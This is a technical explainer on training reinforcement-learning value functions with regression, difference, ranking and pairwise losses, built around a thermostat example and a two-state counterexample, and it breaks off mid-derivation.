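# Ranking-based and pairwise-comparison objectives for value learning in reinforcement learning

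## What does a policy need from a value function?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. Most methods learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, or from an action in that situation. Value functions are usually trained by regression, which moves each estimate towards a target number. But the agent only has to pick one action over the others, and a comparison can be enough for that. Some methods therefore train value functions on comparisons, using either the gap between two values or only which of the two is larger.

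*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains the basic terms using a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The actions are to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule the thermostat uses to choose an action in each state. Our running example is this thermostat with one more setting, so that at 65°F it can choose between off, low and high.

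The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 10. Discounting can determine whether one action is better than another. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a corridor with a single rewarding exit. From its middle cell, with γ = 1, a step towards the exit and a step away from it are both worth 1, since the agent can reach the exit eventually either way. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and about 0.73.

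Three quantities measure how good a state or action is under a given policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose that at 65°F the action values are 8 for high, 7 for low and 3 for off, and that the policy still picks each setting with probability one third. Then V is 6 and the advantages are 2, 1 and −3. The average of the advantages, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is always zero.

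The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them from experience. A learned value function that guides or selects the policy's actions is a critic. One way to train it, Monte Carlo estimation, is to run the policy to the end of an episode, add up the discounted rewards and move the estimate towards the total. That total is noisy, because it sums many random rewards. Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes an update after a single step. From state s the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′, and then

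V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where η is the learning rate. Say the room is at 63°F, the heater runs on high, the reward is 0 and the room reaches 65°F. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If the estimate for 63°F was 5, the error is 0.4, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 5.04. For a neural network the same idea becomes a squared-error loss, (y − V(s))², in which the training code treats the target y = r + γV(s′) as a constant. Q-learning does this for action values, with the largest Q(s′,a′) in place of V(s′). Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is bootstrapping.

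### Picking the best action

A greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q, so it depends only on the within-state ordering, which is the order of the available actions with the state held fixed. At 65°F the policy chooses "high", and it would still do so if the critic's scores were 3, 2 and 1, or 800, −5 and −6. Applying any strictly increasing function f to Q(s,a) leaves the maximising action unchanged. The function may differ from one state to the next, so a critic could use one scale at 65°F and another at 40°F without changing any greedy choice.

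If the available actions are always the same, only the top of that order matters. The rest matters when the available actions vary. In best-of-K selection, for example, the agent samples K candidate actions and takes the one that the critic scores highest. If the sample contains only the actions low and off, the critic must rank those two correctly.

All this holds for a critic that scores actions. If a critic scores only states, the greedy choice is the action with the largest R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so the scale of the state values matters. For example, with γ = 0.9, an action with reward 1 that leads to a state of value 3 totals 3.7, while an action with reward 0 that leads to a state of value 6 totals 5.4. Dividing all state values by ten preserves their order but changes the totals to 1.27 and 0.54, so the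 choice flips. Adding the same constant c to every state value, including those of terminal states, still doesn't affect the choice, because every action's total changes by γc.

### Adjusting a policy by its gradient

Policy-gradient methods gradually adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. The theorem behind them, from *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999), shows that an agent can estimate this direction from experience using an approximate action-value or advantage function. Murphy writes the gradient as an average of Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) over the states and actions that the policy visits, where Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses it.

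Subtracting from Q any number b(s) that depends only on the state does not change the policy gradient. The subtraction removes b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) from the contribution of state s, and this term is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. Choosing b(s) = V(s) turns Q into the advantage, so the policy gradient depends on Q only through the advantages.

The differences between action values can affect the policy's gradient even when their order stays the same. If the thermostat's policy has one adjustable preference per setting, turned into probabilities by a softmax (exponentiate, then normalise), the gradient for each preference is π(a|s)A(s,a). This is +2/3 for high, +1/3 for low and −1 for off. Adding 100 to all three action values leaves these gradients unchanged. Changing the values from 8, 7 and 3 to 8, 4 and 3 lowers the average to 5 and makes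 the advantages 3, −1 and −2. The order and the greedy choice stay the same, but the gradient now lowers the preference for low instead of raising it.

The offset cancels on average, but each sampled update still contains it. A large offset therefore makes the updates noisy, which is the practical reason for subtracting V(s). Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026), in *Relative Value Learning*, show that a leftover constant doesn't change the expected gradient but increases the variance of the gradient estimate by a term that grows with the square of the constant.

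Some methods compute an improved policy directly by weighting actions in proportion to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, the thermostat would choose high, low and off about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. Adding 100 to every Q does not change these probabilities, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) points out that this depends on all actions sharing one temperature, in its discussion of a rule that gives each action its own multiplier inside the exponential. Such a rule has to use advantages, because with raw action values it can favour the worse action. For example, if the multiplier is 0.8 for high and 1 for low, advantages give exponents of 1.6 and 1, which correctly favour high, while raw action values give 6.4 and 7, which favour low.

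### Building one value on another

Bootstrapping requires more of a value function than either of these uses. The target r + γV(s′) adds a reward to a value, so the two must be in the same units, and a rank cannot replace V(s′). Even a uniform offset makes the targets inconsistent with the values. If every state value in the example were 100 too high, the target for 63°F would be 0.9 × 106 = 95.4, whereas a consistently shifted target would be 105.4. Further updates would keep lowering the estimates, because for γ < 1 only one set of values satisfies the equation that TD learning is meant to solve. Höftmann and colleagues calculate that keeping an offset c would require raising every reward by (1 − γ)c, which is 10 in this example.

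An offset in a single state is worse, because it becomes an error in the comparison between actions one step earlier. Suppose the critic rates all three settings at 65°F ten points too high. The greedy choice at 65°F is still right, and the policy gradient there is unaffected. But suppose also that from 63°F the high setting leads to 65°F, while the low setting leads only to 64°F. The inflated value then raises the target for high by 9 and leaves the target for low unchanged.

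### Absolute values, differences, order

One can train a critic on three kinds of information. Pointwise regression, which includes standard TD learning, fits each value to its own numerical target, with the aim of getting everything right, including the offset.

Difference regression fits the gap between two values to the gap between their targets. For the thermostat, high should exceed low by 1 and low should exceed off by 4. This removes the offset, but how much information is lost depends on what is compared. Comparing actions in the same state leaves the general level of that state undetermined, so one constant per state is lost. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and Ha, 2026) studies this version in a one-step setting, where an agent sees a context, chooses an action and receives a reward. Part of the reward depends only on the context, and subtracting two rewards from the same context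 removes it. Höftmann and colleagues instead use a critic that takes two states and estimates V(s_i) − V(s_j), with a sign that reverses when the states are swapped. This loses only one constant for the whole problem, so the critic can still estimate how much better 69°F is than 65°F.

Training on order alone discards the size of the gaps between values. A ranking loss penalises a critic for putting options in the wrong order, so the critic may satisfy it with gaps of almost any size. *RankQ* (2026), for instance, ranks slightly altered versions of a successful action above more heavily altered ones, and those above random actions. Its ranking loss becomes small once the order is right, and then does little to change the scores. *RankQ* also uses ordinary TD training, which sets the magnitudes of the scores.

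The table shows which scores for the thermostat's three actions at 65°F would count as correct under each objective.

| Scores for high, low, off | Absolute values | Differences | Order alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 3 | correct | correct | correct |
| 108, 107, 103 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 8, 4, 3 | wrong | wrong | correct |

Repeated comparisons of the same two options, whether by people or by noisy measurements, do not always give the same result. The standard model of this is Bradley-Terry, which assigns each option a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i/(p_i + p_j). Lambert shows that writing each strength as e^r, where r is the option's score, turns this into the logistic function of the score difference, 1/(1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)). If the thermostat's values were the scores, a judge would prefer high to low 73% of the time and high to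 off 99.3% of the time. Adding 100 to all the scores would change neither figure, but doubling the scores would raise the 73% to 88%. The frequency of the judgements therefore carries information about the gaps between scores, even though each judgement records only an order. The gaps are measured in log-odds, which is not guaranteed to match the unit of reward.

### Measuring a wrong order and what it costs

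Kendall's tau measures how far two orderings agree. It is the number of pairs of options that both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. A critic that scores the high, low and off settings 7, 8 and 3 gets one of the three pairs wrong, so its tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

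Regret is the value lost by choosing the option the learned function scores highest instead of the best option. At 65°F, the same critic picks low, which is worth 7, when high is worth 8, so the regret is 1. Regret can also be averaged over a set of states. Even in this small example, either measure can change without the other. A critic with scores of 8, 3 and 7 also has one pair wrong and the same tau, but it picks high and has no regret. Scores of 1, 8 and 3 put high last and lower tau to −0.33, but the choice is still low and the regret is still 1. Tau counts every pair equally, whatever the gap in value between the two options, while regret depends only on the true value of the option that scores highest.

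## How can a more accurate value function lead to worse decisions?

Suppose an agent can move to either of two states, whose true values are 10 and 5. One value function estimates them at 15 and 0, so each estimate is off by 5. Another estimates them at 7 and 8, so each is off by 3. The second has the smaller mean squared error, 9 against 25, but it leads the agent to choose the worse state. Weaver and Baxter (1999) gave this example in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* and showed that TD learning can also reduce error at the expense of the ordering, starting with the states in the right order and ending with them in the wrong one.

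### A system with two states

Their simplest system has states A and B and two actions, which work the same way from either state. Action a1 leads to A with probability 0.8 and otherwise to B. Action a2 leads to B with probability 0.8 and otherwise to A. The only reward is 1, for a step that starts and ends in B, so the best policy always chooses a2. With a discount factor of 0.5, the state values under that policy satisfy

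V(A) = 0.5 [0.2 V(A) + 0.8 V(B)]

V(B) = 0.8 [1 + 0.5 V(B)] + 0.2 × 0.5 V(A),

which gives V(A) = 0.64 and V(B) = 1.44.

The critic multiplies a single feature of each state, which is 2 for A and 1 for B, by its one adjustable weight, w. Its value estimates are therefore 2w for A and w for B. The agent picks the action more likely to lead to the state with the higher estimate, so it behaves optimally if w is negative and chooses a1 everywhere if w is positive.

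Weaver and Baxter trained the critic with TD(λ), a family of methods that runs from one-step TD learning at λ = 0 to Monte Carlo estimation at λ = 1. With a linear critic, TD(1) converges to the weight with the smallest squared error, counting each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it. The optimal policy spends 20% of its time in A and 80% in B, so

w = (0.2 × 2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 1 × 1.44) / (0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 1²) = 0.88.

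This weight has the wrong sign. It puts A at 1.76 and B at 0.88.

| Weight | Estimate for A (true value 0.64) | Estimate for B (true value 1.44) | Weighted squared error | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (start of training) | −20 | −10 | 190 | B, correct |
| −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 5.0 | B, correct |
| 0.88 (end of training) | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.5 | A, wrong |

Training started at w = −10, where the estimates were very inaccurate but the policy was optimal. It cut the error by a factor of almost 400 but reversed the policy, so the agent now always chooses a1. This policy has a value of only 0.04 from A and 0.24 from B. An agent that also counted the immediate reward would do a little better. With the final estimates, it would still choose a2 in B but would choose a1 in A, which lowers the value of A from 0.64 under the optimal policy to 0.23.

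The mistake arises because both true values are positive. Fitting their general level well requires a positive weight, and any positive weight puts A above B. The weight in the middle row of the table gets the difference between the states exactly right, but its error is ten times that of the final weight. Bootstrapping is not the cause, since one-step TD learning settles at a weight of about 0.73 and makes the same mistake.

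A higher discount factor makes this problem worse. The two values differ by 0.8 at any discount factor, but at 0.95 they are 12.16 and 12.96, so almost all of the squared error comes from their overall level. Weaver and Baxter found the same failure in a three-state system with values of 12.16, 12.16 and 12.96 and a critic with two weights. Their remedy, STD(λ), trains the critic on differences between states that the agent could have reached from the same state.

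### A test in backgammon

Weaver and Baxter built these small systems to fail, so they also looked for the effect in backgammon. They modelled their program on TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon player, which learned by TD from games against itself. Their critic was a network with 209 inputs and no hidden layer. They measured its strength over at least 2,000 games against PUBEVAL, a fixed hand-coded opponent. In about half of the training runs, the win rate rose, dropped noticeably and then recovered to about 0.8.

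The drop alone does not show that play worsened without a loss of accuracy, because the critic's error might have risen at the same time. Measuring that error is difficult in self-play, where every update changes the policy and therefore the true values. Weaver and Baxter therefore froze one network from the declining stretch of a run, after 6,500 games. The frozen network played while a copy of it learned by watching.

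They then collected 2,000 positions from games between the frozen network and PUBEVAL, played each one out 200 times and took the average result as its true value. The critic's error was the mean squared difference between its estimates and these averages. As the copy trained, its win rate against PUBEVAL fell from 0.46 to 0.30. The error rose at first, which could explain the early drop in win rate, but it then fell by half while the win rate kept falling.

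This is good evidence that the effect can occur in a real game, though it comes from one run of a very simple network. In backgammon self-play, the dip was smaller with lower learning rates or larger λ, and the programs recovered from it to reach a good policy. In the two-state system, however, training ends at the bad policy.

### When accuracy is enough

If every estimated action value is within e of the truth, taking the greedy action loses at most 2e in value at that step. The greedy action's true value is at least its estimate minus e. That estimate is at least as high as the best action's estimate, which is at least the best action's true value minus e. The greedy action must therefore be the best one in any state where the action gap, the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions, is above 2e. In the thermostat example, high is worth 8 and low is worth 7, so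 errors below 0.5 cannot change the choice.

These losses add up over time. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, write the regret as the average one-step loss over the states the learned policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. The regret is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ). This bound is 20e when γ = 0.9, and it goes to zero as e does.

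So if the error shrinks everywhere, the policy must eventually become good. Accuracy and decisions can conflict only when something keeps the errors large where they affect a choice. In the two-state system, the restricted function class does this. If the critic could also add a constant to both estimates, a weight of −0.8 and a constant of 2.24 would fit both values exactly, and the conflict would disappear. Limited data can have a similar effect, because noise shifts each action's estimate differently.

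Third, the errors may be uneven. Squared error is averaged over states, so it can fall because the critic improves in states where the choice was already obvious. Errors can also be uneven within one state. If the scores for all three thermostat settings are off by the same amount, the critic's choice doesn't change, but a critic that scores them 7.4, 7.6 and 3 chooses the wrong setting even though no score is off by more than 0.6.

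Further training does not always remove such errors. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) studies agents that learn state values and use a separate model of rewards and transitions to compare actions. It gives a three-step problem in which the only fault is an error of η in the model's predicted rewards in one state. The policy's loss stays close to 2γη however long training continues.

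### How often the gap is small

The bound of 2e per step assumes the worst in every state. In practice, agents often behave almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off, and in 2011 Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, explained this by the distribution of action gaps. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, later put the reasoning simply. Where the gap is large, a wrong choice is expensive but unlikely. Where it is small, a wrong choice is likely but cheap. (They used this to train policies as classifiers, with mistakes weighted by the gap.)

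To get a bound, Farahmand assumes that the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ. A larger ζ means that near-ties are rarer. States with an exact tie don't count, since any choice there is right. If all errors are below e, the critic's preferred action can be wrong only where the gap is at most 2e. That happens in at most c(2e)^ζ of the states and loses at most 2e each time, so the average loss per step is at most c(2e)^(1+ζ). With c = 1 and ζ = 1, an error of 0.1 gives an average loss of at most 0.04, and halving the error lowers that bound to 0.01. The full theorem, for problems with two actions, multiplies the bound by a constant that depends on which states the policy reaches.

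Farahmand illustrated the effect on a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. He computed the values by value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman update to every state. Over k iterations, the error shrank roughly as γ^k, while the policy's loss shrank faster, roughly as γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 iterations reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to about 0.9%.

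Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to any finite number of actions and to learning from a fixed dataset. They proved that when estimation error shrinks as 1/√n in the number n of observed transitions, as it usually does, regret shrinks as (1/√n)^(1 + ζ). For linear value functions over continuous states, ζ is typically 1 and regret falls as 1/n, so halving it takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. With finitely many states, the smallest nonzero gap is fixed, and regret falls exponentially once the errors are well below it. In their simulation with two actions and between 64 and 512 transitions, regret fell as n^(−0.96), close to the predicted n^(−1).

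Kolomeytsev showed in 2026 that the exponent in such bounds cannot be improved in general. For the loss from a single update, the exponent is 1 + ζ for the plain average over states and 1 + ζ/2 for the root mean square, which gives more weight to the few states with large losses. His proof constructs a problem whose gaps run continuously down to zero. The errors raise one action's value and lower the other's, so the critic ranks the two actions wrongly in every state with a gap below 2e.

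None of this applies directly when actions are continuous. If the thermostat had a dial instead of three settings, some position would always be almost as good as the best one, and the action gap would be zero. Wang and colleagues replace the gap with how fast value falls with distance from the best action. Suppose the loss at distance d from the best action is at least g·d², and the critic's error changes by at most Λ·d between two actions that are d apart. The critic gives its chosen action the highest value, so the true loss can't exceed the difference between the critic's errors at the chosen and best actions, which is at most Λ·d. Then g·d² ≤ Λ·d, so the chosen action is within Λ/g of the best one and the loss is at most Λ²/g.

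This bound depends on how much the error varies between neighbouring actions, not on the error's overall size. If Λ shrinks as 1/√n and g is bounded away from zero, regret falls as 1/n. If the error can vary arbitrarily between neighbouring actions, regret is only guaranteed to fall as 1/√n.

The general result replaces the square with a power p and lets the error change by at most Λ·d^q. It also allows some states to have nearly flat peaks, by assuming that the share of states with g below t is at most proportional to t^(1/m). Regret then falls as n^(−min{p/(2(p−q)), (m+1)/(2m)}), apart from a logarithmic factor when the two terms are equal. For example, with p = 2, q = 1 and m = 2, the flat states limit the rate to n^(−0.75). Wang and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so no method can guarantee a faster rate from these assumptions alone.

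These results weaken the case for abandoning regression, because they show that a regressed critic can produce good decisions well before its values are accurate. But they all depend on the estimates converging to the true values in every state, which the critic in the two-state system cannot achieve even with more data.

### Widening the gap

If small gaps make a critic fragile, one response is to make them larger. Small gaps are common when an agent acts many times a second, because a single action then changes little. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016) also give a second cause, which is that the optimal value of a bad action assumes the agent takes it once and behaves perfectly afterwards.

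"Increasing the Action Gap" gives the example of an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but carries an even chance of ending in a permanently bad state. Abstaining is worth 0 and eating once and then abstaining is worth −ε, so the gap between the two actions is only ε. A policy of always eating is worth −ε/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly twice as bad when γ is close to 1. The paper's consistent Bellman operator assigns this lower value to eating, because its update assumes that the agent repeats an action that leaves it in the same state.

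Advantage learning, which Leemon Baird proposed in 1999, widens the gap more generally. In the form that Bellemare and colleagues use, the update is

Q(s,a) ← R(s,a) + γE[max_b Q(s′,b)] − α [max_b Q(s,b) − Q(s,a)],

with α between 0 and 1. The first two terms are the ordinary Q-learning target. The last term lowers the score of every action in proportion to how far it already is behind the best one. Once the scores settle, the best action keeps its true value and every gap is 1/(1 − α) times as large. If the optimal values at 65°F were 8, 7 and 3, then α = 0.5 would lead to scores of 8, 6 and −2. Bootstrapping still works because the targets use only the highest score in each state, and that one remains in units of reward.

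Bellemare and colleagues proved that these properties hold for any update that lowers a score below its ordinary target by at most α times the action's current gap. If the scores are stored exactly, the best value in each state still converges to the optimum, suboptimal actions remain suboptimal, and no gap ends up smaller than it would under the ordinary update.

A wider gap between two actions' scores makes the choice safer only if the errors grow less than the gap does. Let D be the difference between the scores and D* its true value. If the values of later states stay fixed, each update replaces D with D* + αD plus any new error. With α = 0.9 and no errors, D settles at ten times D*. Errors that are independent from one update to the next partly cancel, so they grow only about 2.3 times. An error that is the same in every update, such as one caused by a restricted function class, also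 grows tenfold, so the choice is no safer than before. Advantage learning should therefore help against noise, but much less against the kind of failure in the two-state system.

Bellemare and colleagues changed only the update rule of DQN, a neural network that learns Atari games by Q-learning. After 100 million frames of training, advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 of 60 games and significantly lower on one. A variant that also favours repeating the previous action was better on 35 and worse on one. Advantage learning improved scores by a median of 8.4% and a mean of 27.0%, so a minority of games accounted for much of the gain.

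It is less clear that the wider gaps caused it. On Space Invaders, where the researchers compared the learned functions directly, the gaps were much wider, but the value estimates were also lower and more realistic. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates, and this bias is strongest when the estimates are close together. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that wider gaps reduce this bias, which would be a benefit separate from protecting the order.

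Gap-increasing updates are still used. *Robust Iterative Value Conversion* (2024) applies one to robots running on low-power neural chips, to make the learned policy less sensitive to approximation error. *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) uses a related update in an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside a critic, and proves that the update has the same two properties in a limiting case.

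*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Schaul and colleagues implicitly question the idea of widening the action gap. They found that the order of actions often changes while a deep network trains, and that these changes make the agent try different actions. An update that fixes the order early could remove some of that exploration.

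## Which losses train a function to order or compare, and what does each one learn?

Advantage learning widens the gaps between actions, but it still fits each score to its own target. A pairwise loss instead acts on two scores at once. For two actions in the same state, let d be the critic's score for the better action minus its score for the worse one, and let d* be the true difference between their values. The critic has the order right if d is above zero, and the gap right if d equals d*. The common pairwise losses are all functions of d.

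| Loss | Value for one pair | Slope with respect to d |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if d ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 wherever it exists |
| Hinge | max(0, m − d) | −1 while d < m, then 0 |
| Logistic (softplus) | log(1 + e^(−d)) | −1/(1 + e^d) |
| Margin-adjusted logistic | log(1 + e^(m − d)) | −1/(1 + e^(d − m)) |
| Squared difference | (d − d*)² | 2(d − d*) |

The 0-1 loss counts the pairs that a function puts in the wrong order. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also counts ties as wrong. A small change in the scores almost never changes this count, so the loss's gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent can't use it. The hinge and logistic losses are surrogates for the 0-1 loss, which means they are substitutes with a useful gradient.

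When the slope is negative, a training step raises the better action's score and lowers the worse one's by the same amount. The hinge loss does this at a constant rate until the better action leads by the margin m, and then stops. The logistic loss has a slope of −0.88 at d = −2, −0.5 at a tie and −0.12 at d = 2, so its steps are largest for reversed pairs but never shrink to zero. It is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the better action wins, and Lambert derives it as the maximum-likelihood loss for reward models. Adding a margin m shifts the logistic curve to the right, so the slope is close to zero only once d is well above m. The squared difference loss is the only one in the table that also penalises a lead for being too large.

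A listwise loss handles more than two options together. The usual one comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best option out of all of them, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three actions with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, listed from best to worst, the probability of the correct ranking is

e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃)) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + e^(s₃)),

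and the loss is its negative logarithm. At each choice, the gradient step raises the correct option's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other remaining score in proportion to that option's probability. With two options, this is the logistic loss. If only the best action matters, one can keep just the first factor, which gives the ordinary classification loss.

### Three actions and two estimates

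Suppose the true values of three actions are 10, 9.5 and 2. Estimate A scores them 9, 9.4 and 2.1, and estimate B scores them 3, 1 and 0. A's scores are close to the true values, but A ranks the second action first, so choosing its top-scored action yields 0.5 less than the best action would. B ranks all three actions correctly even though its scores are far from the true values.

| Loss | Estimate A | Estimate B | Lower for |
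|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.34 | 41.75 | A |
| Squared difference, summed over pairs | 2.06 | 69.5 | A |
| 1 − correlation with the true values | 0.005 | 0.21 | A |
| 0-1, summed over pairs | 1 | 0 | B |
| Hinge with m = 1, summed over pairs | 1.4 | 0 | B |
| Logistic, summed over pairs | 0.91 | 0.49 | B |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.91 | 0.48 | B |

The true gaps are 0.5, 8 and 7.5. A's gaps are −0.4, 6.9 and 7.3, with squared errors of 0.81, 1.21 and 0.04. B's gaps are 2, 3 and 1, with squared errors of 2.25, 25 and 42.25. The logistic loss doesn't use the sizes of the true gaps. A's reversed pair contributes 0.913 to it and A's other two pairs less than 0.002 together, while B's three pairs contribute 0.13, 0.05 and 0.31.

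A loss that ignores the offset therefore doesn't necessarily teach the order. B's scores are 5.83 too low on average, and the square of that offset accounts for 34.03 of its mean squared error of 41.75. Taking differences removes this part but leaves 7.72, compared with 0.23 for A, because the gaps between B's scores are much too small. Removing the scale as well doesn't reverse the result. In *Gradient Aligned Regression via Pairwise Losses*, Zhu, Yang and Jerby (2024) normalise the differences before comparing them and show that the resulting loss equals one minus the Pearson correlation. This loss is still lower for A, whose scores follow the spacing of the true values much more closely.

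Training on squared differences need not end at estimate A. Another small gradient step from A would raise the first action's score and lower the other two, which is the right correction. With enough data and a flexible enough critic, the squared difference loss reaches the right gaps and therefore the right order. The choice between A and B matters when the critic cannot fit the gaps exactly, as in Weaver and Baxter's two-state system.

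The logistic loss, too, depends on more than the order of the scores. Dividing B's scores by ten leaves the order correct but raises the summed loss from 0.49 to 1.80, above A's 0.91.

### What the data determine

Many critics can fit the same data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether this matters. A source of data is sufficient for a task if all reward functions that would have produced the same data also give the same result in the task. For example, the order of the actions in every state is sufficient for a greedy policy but not for bootstrapping.

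With the logistic loss, the labels must be noisy to determine more than the order of the actions. Suppose repeated comparisons favour one action with probability p, and let d be its learned score minus the other action's. The average loss is p log(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^d), which is smallest at d = log(p/(1 − p)). If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, this value is the difference between the two underlying scores, so the loss recovers that difference given enough comparisons. Skalse and colleagues found the same pattern when whole courses of action are compared. Noisy Bradley-Terry judgements carry information about the size of the returns, while noiseless judgements carry information only about their order.

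A Gaussian noise model also allows this. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (2020) proves that if each value has Gaussian noise with known variance, comparisons recover the values up to an additive constant. But the recovered gaps depend on which noise model is assumed. In the thermostat example, win rates of 73% and 99.3% corresponded to gaps of 1 and 5 under Bradley-Terry. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 for each value, they correspond to gaps of about 0.87 and 3.5, so the second gap is about four times the first instead of five. A wrong noise model can therefore distort the relative sizes of gaps as well as their unit.

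When the labels contain no errors, p is 1 for every pair and the logistic loss has no minimum, because widening a correct lead always lowers it. Doubling B's scores to 6, 2 and 0 cuts the summed loss from 0.49 to 0.15, and multiplying them by ten cuts it to less than 0.0001. The gaps then reflect how long training lasted and how strongly it restrained the weights, rather than anything about the actions. Leads grow more slowly as they widen. If the scores are free parameters, going from a tie to a lead of 10 takes about 145 times as long as going from a tie to a lead of 5. Still, doubling B's scores raises the probability that a softmax policy built on them chooses the first action from 84% to 98%, with no new information.

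This case is common in value learning because the labels often come from sorting numerical returns or value estimates. It can also arise with noisy judges if each pair is compared only once and the results happen not to contradict each other. The hinge loss avoids the growth because it is zero once the gap reaches the margin. Replacing each hard label with a probability computed from the numerical gap d*, 1/(1 + e^(−d*)), also avoids it, because this moves the minimum of the logistic loss to d = d*. *RankQ* instead adds ordinary TD training, which fixes the scale.

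None of the losses in the first table determines the overall level of a state's scores. *PerSPL* (2026), which studies reward models for individual users, illustrates this by splitting each pair of scores into a difference and a mean. The logistic loss depends only on the difference, so a model can order the answers to each prompt correctly while its scores for different prompts are not comparable. *PerSPL* adds a penalty on the mean to correct this.

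### Mistakes that cost 0.5 and mistakes that cost 8

In the three-action example, confusing the first two actions loses 0.5 in value, and confusing the first with the third loses 8. If the critic scores the worse action 0.4 above the better one, the logistic loss is 0.91 for either pair. This matters only if the critic can't order every pair correctly.

Suppose a critic has to give three states the same action values. Action 1 is better by 8 in one state, and action 2 is better by 0.5 in the other two. The plain logistic loss has two comparisons favoring action 2 and one favoring action 1, so at its minimum the critic scores action 2 higher by log 2, or about 0.69. Always choosing action 2 gives an average regret of 8/3, or about 2.67, compared with about 0.33 for always choosing action 1.

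Multiplying each pair's loss by its true gap corrects this. The total weight is now 8 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, so action 1 leads by log 8, or 2.08. The squared difference loss ranks action 1 first without weights, because its minimum is at the average gap of 2.33. The same arithmetic applies when the three cases are random returns in a single state. An action that usually loses by a little and sometimes wins by a lot can have the higher expected return, but an unweighted ranking loss will still put it second.

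Weighting each pair by its true gap also links the loss to regret. If the critic picks a suboptimal action, it must have ranked that action above the best one or tied with it, and the true gap between the two is the regret. The weighted 0-1 loss, summed over all pairs, is therefore at least as large as the regret. The logistic loss of a reversed or tied pair is at least log 2, so dividing the weighted logistic loss by log 2 gives another upper bound. For estimate A, the weighted logistic loss is 0.47 and the bound is 0.68, against a true regret of 0.5. For B, the regret is zero but the bound is 4.0, because B has leads of only 3 and 1 on the two pairs that matter most. The weighted logistic loss is lower for A, even though only B picks the best action.

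The other common fix is a margin that grows with the true gap. At a lead of 1, the plain logistic loss has a slope of −0.27 for every pair. With m = d*, the slope is −0.38 for a pair with a true gap of 0.5 and almost −1 for a pair with a true gap of 8, so the pair where a mistake loses more value gets a larger correction. But the slope never falls below −1, so in the example with three indistinguishable states, the two small pairs together still outweigh the large one, and action 2 ends up ahead by about 0.5. Margins of this size also bring back much of the need for accurate gaps. The margin-adjusted loss is 3.4 for A and 11.7 for B.

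The evidence for margins is mixed. According to Lambert, Meta used them to train the reward model for its Llama 2 language model, with larger margins for stronger preferences. For example, if the margin is the difference between two ratings, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin term after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

If the true gaps are unknown, the weights can be based on observed returns instead. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) trained agents offline with a squared hinge loss that ranks the action in the dataset above every other action in that state. They warned that on data from a poor policy, such a loss mainly favours frequent actions. They weighted the loss by exp((V − V̄)/β), where V is the observed return from the state, V̄ is the average return and β is 0.5.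 A return one unit above average therefore counts about 7.4 times as much as an average one. This weighting favours actions from successful episodes, although a high return may be due to a good state rather than a good action.

### The cost of using every pair

With n actions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten actions and 130,816 for 512. For the squared difference loss, a centring identity avoids computing them all. Let e_i be the error in the score of action i and ē the average error. Then

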